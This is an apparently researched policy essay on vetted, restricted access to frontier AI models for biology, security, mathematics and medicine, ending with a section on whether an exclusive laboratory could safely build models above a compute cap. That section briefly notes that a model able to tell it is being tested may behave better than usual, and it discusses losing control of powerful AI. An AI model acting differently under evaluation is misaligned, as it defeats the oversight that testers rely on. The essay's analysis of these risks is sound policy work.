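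Competition gave Anthropic a reason to fix the elementary cases quickly. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models said users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. An exclusive laboratory wouldn't lose customers this way. It might leave an overly broad filter in place for years, because its managers would take the blame for a disaster but probably not for a drug that nobody discovered.

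### How strong is the evidence of misuse?

Vetting delays honest scientists and excludes some of them, so it matters how much a dangerous person would gain without vetting. Hong and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also ask mid-2025 AI models for help. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material.

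About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. But fewer than ten people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The trial is also weak evidence about people who already have some training, who need less help and may be better at using it. The models it tested are now well over a year old.

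Anthropic's assessment of its newer models is much more worrying. The company says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. For the next version, Anthropic ran automated tests, had experts try to extract dangerous help, and held a tabletop exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. It concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessor but did not reach the next risk tier in the company's safety policy.

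These tests cover recent models, but they are otherwise weaker evidence than the trial. A tabletop exercise can't show whether someone would succeed in the lab, where most of the novices failed. Anthropic also gave outside evaluators a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other dangers, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones. A randomised trial with the models of late 2026 would be stronger evidence than either the trial or these tests.

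In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked these conversations voluntarily and that no law required it to. Much legitimate research would also fit the description "could have supported". But the people involved were scientists, so a vetting scheme that only confirmed their profession might have let them in.

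This evidence seems strong enough to justify checks on people who want advanced help with pathogens or toxins, but it is far too weak to justify blocking help with nearly all of biology, except as a brief precaution.

### Which institutions qualify?

OpenAI set three conditions for GPT-Rosalind when it launched the model in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation must

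- do legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit,
- have its own governance, compliance and controls against misuse, and
- restrict access to approved users in a secure, well-managed environment.

OpenAI's first named partners were the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research institute. OpenAI was also working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on designing proteins and catalysts. At first it accepted only US organisations that already bought its Enterprise service. On 11 September 2026 it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

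The first condition, a "clear public benefit", is harder to check than the second and third, for which a company can produce a security certificate or a written policy. A treatment for a rare disease may help only a few hundred people at a very high price, and basic research may have no benefit that anyone can name in advance. OpenAI has to settle such cases itself. If a government created an exception for medicine, applicants could reasonably expect it to define "public benefit".

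These conditions also favour large organisations. Moderna has lawyers, compliance staff and a computer security department, while a small hospital or new biotech company with equally good intentions may lack all three. The first access would therefore probably go to the institutions that need the least help. That may be acceptable during a trial period, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement if the exception is meant to spread the benefits of a technology that everyone else has given up.

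OpenAI has a separate route for university laboratories, the Rosalind Academic Plan, but it is open only to those in the United States. Laboratories at foreign universities need an Enterprise or Business agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that one laboratory's approval does not extend to other departments, even for people with an email address from the same university. This is sensible, since a university may contain both an excellent vaccine group and a laboratory with careless biosafety.

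Anthropic's programme started with a narrower group. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add more domestic and international partners.

### Approving the work and the people

OpenAI can't tell from an institution's reputation what a particular team wants to do, so it asks about the research and the intended use. The applicant must be a verified member of the organisation with authority to represent it. A verified owner or administrator must then accept the terms and authorise activation. When different people complete these two steps, one employee can't enrol the whole company alone.

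How much an approved organisation receives depends on the programme and the tier.

| Programme or tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Discovery (OpenAI) | Eligible organisations | An existing Rosalind 5.5 model for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments | Both Research models |
| Rosalind Research (OpenAI) | Eligible organisations, subject to further review if they start in Discovery | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Use in products for outside customers, as in Discovery |
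| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life-science professionals, at first only in US organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | Whatever the safeguards in other fields block |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser cybersecurity safeguards | Whatever the user's tier doesn't cover |

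Tiers let a company grant partial access. OpenAI can give a group that studies published genomes a model for everyday work without deciding whether to trust the group with the most sensitive biology. But drawing the boundary between tiers is difficult in the same way as drawing the boundary of a classifier. Planning an experiment counts as everyday work in the Discovery tier, yet experiments differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so OpenAI adds safeguards specific to that tier.

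The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*). A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. In October 2026 Anthropic merged the programme with Project Glasswing, through which organisations that secure the most critical software had received Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the same reason for vetting as in biology: a skill that helps a defender find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it.

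Security work is probably easier to vet than virus research. A red team can show a contract in which a computer system's owner agrees to the attack, but no equivalent document would show that a virus experiment is safe. A biosafety committee's approval comes closest, but it covers only the experiment the scientist described, and plans change as results come in.

An institution could judge each project separately, as Anthropic does in AI for Science, a programme that gives researchers free credits for its models. Reviewers consider a proposal's scientific merit, its potential impact and whether the model would be useful for it, and they screen it for research that could enable harm. However, the programme doesn't offer participants any nonpublic models. An exception for medicine would probably need to review both the project, as a funder does, and the applicant, as a security officer does.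 That would be slow, because scientists already wait months for grants and would also need a second committee's approval.

Institutions do most of the checking of individuals. An administrator at an approved company invites colleagues to the workspace and decides which ones may use GPT-Rosalind. In the Academic Plan, the head of the laboratory controls access. These people know their colleagues much better than OpenAI could, but they also want the work done, and the head of a laboratory is the person least likely to report their own laboratory.

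### A controlled place to work

Approved users access GPT-Rosalind through a designated workspace in OpenAI's products. OpenAI holds the weights, so a careless user can leak answers, research data or a password, but not the model.

OpenAI limits approval to internal work by authorised people. They may not share their login details or build the model into a service for outsiders. Some organisations may also connect their own software to it, but this needs separate approval because a program can pass along requests from people nobody has vetted.

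An exception to the compute cap would depend on thousands of administrators using ordinary office software settings correctly. A user may hold several roles in a workspace, and a permission that an administrator turns off in one role can still come from another, so OpenAI tells administrators to review every role a user has. In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research also starts with a two-week preview, during which it stays off unless an administrator enables it.

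The workspace also has to protect scientists' confidential data. A drug company won't describe an unpatented molecule to a model if a competitor might learn of it, and a hospital has a legal duty to keep patients' information confidential. OpenAI does not train on its Enterprise customers' data by default, and it supports arrangements for handling American health records. Users can keep large datasets in their own storage and have GPT-Rosalind run particular analyses on them. But the Enterprise protections do not automatically apply to the Academic Plan, so a university laboratory that works with patients' genomes has to check the plan's terms.

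### Who reads the logs?

Of these steps, only monitoring can catch an approved scientist whose purpose has changed. It matters more when safeguards are looser, because the model then answers requests that a classifier would have blocked. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the Cyber Verification Program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for a model without its usual filters.

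OpenAI has two biology tiers, and it monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although Research covers the more advanced work. This makes sense if the additional review before admission gives OpenAI good reason to trust Research users. But if that review fails, the people with access to the most dangerous capabilities will be monitored less. An institution holding above-cap models should probably be reluctant to treat careful vetting as a substitute for monitoring users after admission.

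Anyone who reads the logs will learn what a laboratory is working on, often before it has filed a patent or published. Anthropic has run into this problem with its business customers. Its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would keep a customer's records on cloud infrastructure that the customer controls and check them automatically for misuse. By default, the customer's staff would do any human review.

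This would protect trade secrets well, and it may be enough when the danger is a rogue employee or a stolen password. It would work poorly for a restricted biology model if the institution's leaders were involved in the misuse, since they would be reviewing their own conduct. An exception could give the task to inspectors from outside both the host and the laboratory who are legally bound to confidentiality. They would need to know enough biology to tell a suspicious line of questioning from a merely unusual one, and most people who know that much already work in the field.

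### Renewal and withdrawal

Approval goes out of date even if the scientists do nothing wrong, because people leave, projects change direction, and the company replaces the model with a stronger one. At renewal, reviewers should therefore reassess the users, the work, and whether the original decision makes sense for the new model.

The companies differ on whether an approval extends to new models. Each tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program includes the company's future models, so an approval may cover abilities that nobody had seen when Anthropic granted it. This keeps defenders from falling behind while they wait for a new approval. OpenAI does not automatically extend approval for one GPT-Rosalind model to GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI's approach seems safer for biology, where a modest improvement might turn a useful assistant into a dangerous one, but it requires more reviews,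 and a busy reviewer may start to approve applications by habit.

A host that keeps the weights can easily withdraw access, but doing so can harm people who did nothing wrong, such as a team halfway through a study that relies on the model for analysis. Switching to a weaker model could make the team's later results hard to compare with its earlier ones. An institution would therefore need to be able to suspend access quickly in an emergency and offer a fair appeals process.

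### The shutdown of June 2026

Government action, rather than any user's conduct, caused the largest withdrawal so far. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

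The department's order restricted access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone until 1 July, when the government lifted the restrictions. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* attributes the ban to cybersecurity concerns and notes that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations after the ban ended.

Biologists lost little, because Fable was still sending almost all of their questions to a weaker model. But if the same order had applied to a system that hospitals relied on, doctors in every country would have had to use an older model or do without one for nineteen days, for a reason unrelated to medicine.

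A service that has identified its users can more easily keep running under such an order. A trusted-access programme already verifies organisations and keeps lists of approved people. If it had also recorded nationality, it could have continued to serve the users the order allowed. That would have been better than a total shutdown, except for the people the order excluded.

Those people would include many scientists, since research groups are rarely all of one nationality. A cancer laboratory in Boston may have a Chinese postdoctoral researcher, an Indian statistician and a partner hospital in Nairobi. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, so working in an approved American building would not necessarily solve the problem. The laboratory might have to split a project between those who may use the model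 and those who may not, or choose its staff by nationality.

Nationality is also a poor guide to whether somebody will misuse biology. An order of this kind would shut out a Kenyan malaria researcher with an excellent record and admit an American with none. Governments care about nationality mainly because they fear that rival states will gain from the technology. That concern may be legitimate, but it is different from misuse by an individual, and an exception that promised medical benefits to the world would have to settle in advance which of the two its vetting should address. If the host country's government could bar foreigners at three days' notice, hospitals abroad would be unwise to depend on the model, however carefully the institution had vetted them.

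## Which benefits would survive restricted access?

If a foreign hospital lost access to a restricted model at three days' notice, it would still have any drug the model had already helped discover, but it would lose the model's help with later patients.

If only one laboratory could run above-cap models, everyone else could still benefit from its discoveries, such as a proof or the structure of a drug, because people can use published results without the model. Other benefits require the model at every use, for example when a doctor asks it about a patient. People outside the laboratory would get almost none of these benefits unless it also answered their requests.

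### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

OpenAI tried something close to the first arrangement on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The manuscripts presented solutions or some progress on 372 of them, about 9%. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of its public chatbot.

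Mathematics is unusually well suited to restricted access. A correct proof stays correct after the model is switched off, and readers can check it without trusting its author. A computer can check the proof if somebody translates it into Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. For the rest, readers have to follow the argument themselves or wait for OpenAI to add the code.

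OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The proof assistant Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Three out of 722 is a very low rate, but it counts only mistakes noticed within a day.

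In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* met a higher standard by providing a Lean certificate for each result, all of which came from an internal version of its next model. Requiring the same of a laboratory with exclusive access would be reasonable, since nobody outside could run the model to repeat its work. But this only helps in mathematics and parts of computer science. If the laboratory announced that a molecule shrinks tumours, other scientists would have to test the molecule.

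A proof that passes every check may still be hard to learn from. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians who advise OpenAI described the October results as "the beginning, not the completion". People still have to work out why a proof succeeds and where else its ideas apply, and being able to question the model would help. OpenAI published only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it promised to pay for workshops on the major results and said it was working to release the model. An exclusive laboratory could also hold workshops, but it might never be allowed to release its model.

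### The same kind of result from outside

In November, outside researchers obtained a major result with a model they could use themselves. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the number of possible links, without making random choices. Researchers had known a method that reached this speed with random choices since the 1990s, but for decades they did not know whether it was possible without them.

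The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the paper in a blog post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three researchers wrote that the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had generated the main ideas with minimal intellectual help from people. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

This is weak evidence that a central laboratory would have missed the result. The problem is famous, so anyone drawing up a list of 4,000 problems could have included it. The outsiders mainly contributed the expertise to recognise a correct answer and turn it into a paper others could read. OpenAI's staff would have struggled to do that for 372 problems in many fields at once.

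Aaronson also wrote that this way of working had become standard in theoretical computer science. That is a stronger argument for wide access than the spanning-tree paper, because most research questions are small. A researcher might ask a model whether a lemma is true, learn in an hour that it isn't, and change direction. Nobody would write an application to ask a question that small. A laboratory with exclusive access could probably prove many of the famous theorems, but mathematicians would lose most of this everyday help unless models below the cap could provide it.

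### A diagnostic aid has to be there

Microsoft published a study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 of a system whose benefits are almost entirely of the second kind. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) directs a language model through a diagnosis one step at a time. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts working together. It chooses what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, then orders tests, considers the results and revises its hypotheses. Most medical AI instead examines all the information at once.

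The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and on a separate set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians scored 36% on those cases when they could consult textbooks and online references, and 22% when they couldn't. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated test costs of comparison systems.

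These differences are probably too large to be an accident of how the researchers chose the cases. But the cases were simulations, so the study can't show that any patient would recover sooner. A real patient may forget a symptom or refuse a test. The physicians also worked alone, although a hospital would normally give cases this difficult to a specialist or a team. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. That study should provide much better evidence about ordinary care.

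Suppose the advantage is real and that only ten large American hospitals may run the system. If each treats 100,000 emergency patients a year, the system could help with a million visits. American emergency departments receive roughly 150 million visits a year, so more than 99% of visits would not benefit. Publishing the diagnoses would not solve this, because a correct diagnosis for one patient is of little use to another.

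Those ten hospitals would also need MAI-DxO less than others, because the institutions best able to obtain a licence usually have plenty of specialists. The study compared MAI-DxO with physicians who could not consult a specialist, so its results apply best to small, remote clinics, the kind least likely to get a licence.

A central host could avoid much of this loss by keeping the weights and letting every hospital send it cases. Difficult cases of the kind in the *New England Journal* are rare and can often wait a day, so a fairly slow referral service might handle them. Emergency departments would need quick answers at all hours and a connection that no government would suddenly cut off.

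The world has more than ten million doctors, so opening the service to all of them would make the restriction on users fairly loose. But the host could offer them a narrow service instead of the whole model. A doctor would submit a patient's record through a form and receive only suggested questions, tests and diagnoses. Someone might still smuggle in a request about growing a virus, but the host could refuse anything that didn't look like a medical case, which is easier than judging whether a virologist is honest. For diagnosis, a narrow service with many users seems much better than a general model with few.

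### Would diagnosis need an above-cap model?

The loss also depends on how high the cap is. Microsoft first announced results for MAI-DxO in June 2025, when *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the *New England Journal* cases. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but the models of mid-2025 were evidently good enough for this test. Aguirre put the leading models of that spring at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so under a cap of 10^27, hospitals everywhere could probably have a system about this good without an exception to the cap.

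Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24, nobody could train such a model again without a carveout, though operators could keep running the old ones. Better software around a weaker model might not make up the difference. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that performance depends heavily on the underlying model and that the orchestrator's gains are limited in emergency cases. Those gains are presumably measured against the same model working alone, since the whole system still far outperformed physicians. If so, most of the system's skill in emergency medicine comes from the model, which a low cap would restrict.

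### Drug development is mostly discovery

New drugs seem likely to remain a benefit under restricted access, because patients don't need the model that designed them. The size of that benefit is uncertain, since it depends on how much of the development work a model can speed up.

In The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, forecasts that new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight. He also thinks better safety predictions could double the success rate from 8% to 16%. Both forecasts come from someone whose company would benefit, and nobody has yet measured an effect of that size over a whole development programme.

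Averages for past drugs help show what the forecast requires. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, which the American trade association BIO published with two partners in 2021, found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from the start of human trials to approval, and that about 8% of candidates were approved. The table gives the study's average for each stage, with an assessment of what a model might change.

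| Stage | Average length | What a stronger model might speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Not included in the 10.5 years | Choosing a target, designing molecules, predicting toxicity | Making the molecule, growing cells, watching animals for effects |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety | 2.3 years | Choosing doses and planning the trial | Giving people the drug and waiting for side effects |
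| Phase 2 trial, for early signs of benefit | 3.6 years | Choosing patients who are likely to respond | Recruiting them and following their illness |
| Phase 3 trial, to confirm the benefit | 3.3 years | Finding eligible patients, analysing data | Treating hundreds or thousands of people for long enough |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | Preparing and checking documents | Officials' judgement, inspections of factories |

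If these averages still hold, only about a year and a half of Narasimhan's twelve years comes before human trials, so even a model that designed a perfect molecule instantly couldn't save four or five years there. Most of the saving would have to come from the trials. Some of it could, because companies spend a lot of that time on planning, recruitment and paperwork. But a cancer trial that measures five-year survival has to last five years, and a reserved model wouldn't change that unless regulators accepted an earlier sign of success.

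Recruitment is also partly a problem of delivery. Someone has to search the records of many hospitals to find eligible patients, and an exclusive laboratory would be badly placed to do that. But matching records to a list of criteria probably doesn't need an above-cap model.

The doubled success rate would survive restricted access much better. At an 8% success rate, a company has to start trials of about twelve drugs to get one approved, and doubling the rate to 16% would reduce that to about six. A laboratory could predict each molecule's safety once and send the company the result without giving it access to the model. Individual trials would be no shorter, but the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, and fewer volunteers would take drugs that fail. This may be the best medical argument for an exclusive laboratory, although it assumes that a model above the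 cap would predict safety much better than a specialised one below it.

Anthropic has begun its own drug discovery programmes for diseases that companies consider unprofitable, but they cover only the early work before human trials. A laboratory with exclusive access to the restricted models could do the same, and it would have less reason than a drug company to prefer profitable diseases. It would still need somebody to pay for the trials, which are usually the expensive part.

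Day-to-day laboratory work fits the distinction less neatly. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), representatives of Anthropic and the Allen Institute describe AI agents that help with analysing data, annotating it and coordinating work, which can make a project take years. Anyone can use the final discovery, but the scientists need the model every day until they reach it. Outside scientists would lose this benefit if an exclusive laboratory sent out only finished results, but they could keep it if the laboratory admitted them as users.

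### How many scientists could it serve?

Anthropic is offering an initial 10,000 scientists free or discounted Claude subscriptions for a year. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, the person who registers must be a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a research group) or an equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution, and can then add colleagues. Biologists and chemists in the program don't get Anthropic's strongest models for professional work, so the 10,000 figure is useful here only as an example of scale.

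UNESCO's 2021 *Science Report* counted about 8.85 million full-time-equivalent researchers in the world in 2018, and there are surely more now. 10,000 seats would serve about one in 885 of the 2018 total. Anthropic's *Team plan for scientists terms* allow one plan per laboratory with up to 25 seats, so the offer could reach as few as 400 laboratories if each filled its plan.

CERN has about 12,000 users, or 0.14% of the world's researchers. It serves particle physics well because most of its users share the same few experiments, and thousands of them can work on data from one collider. But cancer researchers would each bring a different question. An institution would need about 88,500 places to serve just 1% of the world's researchers, seven times as many as CERN.

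That number isn't large for a software company. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to provide Claude to more than 30,000 employees of one drug company, Bristol Myers Squibb, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Anthropic launches Claude Science AI tool*. In 2025, it expanded access to about 10,000 people at one American weapons and energy laboratory, according to its announcement *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*.

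A rough calculation suggests that computing power needn't be the main limit either. If each of the 8.85 million researchers asked an above-cap model one hard question a year, and each question took as much computing as an average result in OpenAI's October release, the total would be about 27 million hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That is some 3,000 sessions running day and night. If three experts each spent an hour reviewing every question beforehand, the reviews would also take 27 million hours a year, or the full-time work of about 15,000 people.

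Real use would be heavier than one question a year, and a larger model might cost much more to run. Even so, qualified reviewers may be scarcer than computing power. If so, an institution should not have experts rank requests that are plainly harmless and need little computing. It could accept most mathematical questions through an open queue with an automatic check for danger, and save its experts for projects that need months of computing or involve pathogens.

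Anthropic already separates ordinary use from large projects in a similar way. A laboratory that needs more than its subscription provides can apply to AI for Science for up to $50,000 in credits per project, and *Claude Team plan for scientists* reports that the program has supported hundreds of projects so far. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions to its ten August problems took about $2,000 of computing at the prices of Sol, one of its cheaper models. A $50,000 grant could pay for about 25 such searches. If a reserved model were similarly cheap to use, its host could afford to try it on many questions it seemed unlikely to solve.

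### Would committees choose the wrong questions?

One objection is that the people who choose the questions will choose conventional ones. Reviewers tend to trust established scientists and familiar methods, so an outsider with a strange idea might never get access to the model.

There is some good evidence that committees may be too cautious about novel research. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 researchers rated 15 proposals for medical research and gave lower scores to the most novel ones. This is what one would expect if committees were too cautious, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were mistaken, because highly novel ideas may also fail more often.

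Astronomers have dealt with the same problem for decades. They request several times as much time on the Hubble Space Telescope as is available, and panels of other astronomers decide who gets it. In 1995 Robert Williams, who directed the institute that runs Hubble's science programme, used his reserved observing time to photograph a patch of sky that looked nearly empty. Some prominent colleagues had expected such a long exposure to reveal very little. The picture, known as the Hubble Deep Field, showed about 3,000 galaxies and changed how astronomers study the early universe.

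An institution with a reserved model could give its director, or several independent people, a share of the computing to use without a panel's approval. It could also choose by lottery among proposals that pass a basic check. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to award some of its grants for more adventurous research since 2013.

Since 2018, Hubble's reviewers have also judged proposals without seeing the applicants' names. In the first round, women's proposals did slightly better than men's, reversing the usual pattern of earlier years, and more people who had never led a Hubble project won time. Anonymous review would be harder to arrange for a dangerous model because applicants must be vetted, but one office could check their identities while a separate panel judged their ideas without names.

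Supporters of an exclusive laboratory can reply that outsiders don't need the model if they can have its results. Sharing a proof or a dataset costs almost nothing, and outsiders can do a lot with shared data. Hubble's Deep Field images, for example, went to everyone at once, and astronomers now publish more papers from the telescope's archive than from new observations by the teams that requested them. Some archives have also led amateurs to discoveries. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was looking at public images from another telescope when she noticed a strange glowing cloud, which professional astronomers later observed with Hubble.

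The reply is right about results that already exist, but a model's outputs are less useful for unplanned discoveries than an archive of photographs. A photograph of the sky contains things nobody was looking for, so van Arkel could find one without asking anyone to take another picture. A proof mostly answers the question the model was given. If nobody asks about an obscure enzyme, there may be no output in which an outsider could later find the answer.

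The laboratory could narrow this gap by publishing its failed attempts as well as its successes, and by accepting questions from people unaffiliated with an institution. This would be easy in mathematics. It would be harder in biology, where unusual questions are often the ones that most need checking for danger, and a nervous reviewer can refuse them without ever learning what the answers would have been.

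## Would supervision make an above-cap model safe to build?

A reviewer can turn down a biologist's question only after somebody has built the model that would answer it. Some supporters of a compute cap think nobody should build such a model, not even a careful international laboratory, because people don't yet know how to build very powerful AI without losing control of it. If they are right, a company, an army and MAGIC would all face the same problem, and controlling access to the model would not solve it.

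The objectors also argue that an exemption causes problems wherever governments set the cap. If they set it so low that crossing it is certainly safe, every country will want to cross it for projects it considers vital, and will cite the laboratory that already does. If they set it where safety becomes uncertain, crossing it is unsafe for the laboratory too. The objectors also think people would accept a ban with no exceptions, even for curing cancer, more readily than one that lets a supposedly more responsible group build dangerous models without them.

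### Does it matter who builds it?

The premise that nobody knows how to build an above-cap model safely is well supported for models far beyond existing ones. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) concludes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

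Testing can't fill the gap, for reasons Dalrymple (2024) sets out in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme. Testers can ask a model only a limited number of questions. Those questions can expose a problem, but if they don't, testers still know little about how the model would answer other questions or what it might do once users connect it to other software. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave better than usual.

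But a model can exceed a cap without being nearly this dangerous. People use models above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP every day without catastrophe, so the premise starts to apply at some unknown point above that cap. There is much less experience with models above a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

The claim that the builder makes no difference holds only if the model behaves perfectly until nobody can stop it. If the model shows signs of trouble first, a builder who looks for them and stops will do better than one who doesn't. How much the builder matters therefore depends largely on how much warning people would get. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks there may be little, since abilities can jump from one model to the next.

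The dilemma leaves out a middle case. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so a sensible government would set the cap well below its best guess. A laboratory could work between the cap and that guess. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, for example, a laboratory allowed 2 × 10^25 FLOP could build another GPT-4, which the public used for years.

This is reassuring only if the laboratory also uses the methods of GPT-4's time. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, four years of progress would make the same compute about eighty times as effective, so the new model would be equivalent to one trained with 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP using the old methods. An exception that limits only compute could therefore let the laboratory cross the gap without anyone deciding that it should.

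The safety half of the dilemma doesn't rule out a modest exception that is limited in both compute and methods. The political half is harder to resolve, because if the laboratory reaches twenty times the cap without an accident, other countries can reasonably ask why they may not do the same. The carveouts in the MIRI draft handle this a little better because they give no institution a standing privilege, but they don't reduce the number of countries that would like such a privilege.

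The public already lets surgeons and demolition engineers do dangerous things that are illegal for everyone else, because somebody can check, for example, that a surgeon knows how to operate. The objectors can answer that nobody could pass such a check for building a superhuman AI. That seems right, so the favoured group's greater responsibility is a good argument only for models that people already know how to handle.

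### Ten builders or one

Supporters of an exclusive laboratory can accept much of this and still prefer such a laboratory to the present situation, because fewer builders should mean fewer accidents. Several companies now build the most advanced models, and each could make its own mistake.

Having one laboratory build very powerful models, instead of many developers, would reduce the risk of disaster but not eliminate it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten developers each build such a model, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster by mistake. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. With a single, equally competent laboratory, it would be 1%.

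The risk rises if there is also a 5% chance that the method they all use is unsafe, so that anyone who builds such a model causes a disaster. The ten developers then avoid disaster only if the method is sound and none of them blunders. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.904, or 85.9%, which leaves a 14.1% risk. The same calculation gives a 6.0% risk for the single laboratory.

| Chance that the method is unsafe for everyone | Risk with ten builders | Risk with one builder | Risk if nobody builds |
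|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 50.5% | 0% |

Concentrating the work removes most of the risk from builders' separate mistakes but none of the risk from a bad method, which all builders share. If that shared risk is 5%, concentration still cuts the total risk by more than half. If it is 50%, the number of builders hardly matters. People who oppose any exception tend to think the shared risk is large, so they could accept this arithmetic and still reject the laboratory.

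The example overstates the single laboratory's advantage in one way, because the risk of a blunder applies to each attempt, not each organisation. A laboratory that trains ten models in succession, each with a 1% risk, is back at 9.6%, before counting the risk that the method itself is unsafe. But the example also leaves out two advantages of the single laboratory. Ten competing developers would probably be more careless than one that could take its time, and the single laboratory might discover that the method was unsafe before it built anything dangerous.

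The zeros in the last column assume that everyone obeys the ban. Supporters can make the strongest version of their reply by questioning that assumption, since countries might be more willing to keep a ban if they received medicines from a shared laboratory. Suppose that if the ban collapsed, ten developers would go ahead with the 14.1% risk. A laboratory that was certain to prevent the collapse would be worth its own 6.0% risk only if the chance of collapse without it were above 42%, because 42% of 14.1% is about 6%.

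The laboratory would have to do even more if it couldn't guarantee the ban. If the ban still had a 10% chance of collapse with the laboratory, the chance without it would have to be above 48% for the laboratory to be worth having. A promise of shared medicines seems unlikely to make that much difference to whether governments keep a treaty. But the answer depends heavily on the shared risk. If that were 1% instead of 5%, a laboratory certain to save the ban would be worth having whenever the chance of collapse without it was above 19%.

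### Who could order a stop?

A laboratory's risk isn't fixed, and Hausenloy and colleagues want their proposed laboratory to increase its models' abilities gradually and stop when it can't prove them safe. Having no rivals should help, because the laboratory couldn't use competition to justify weaker safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

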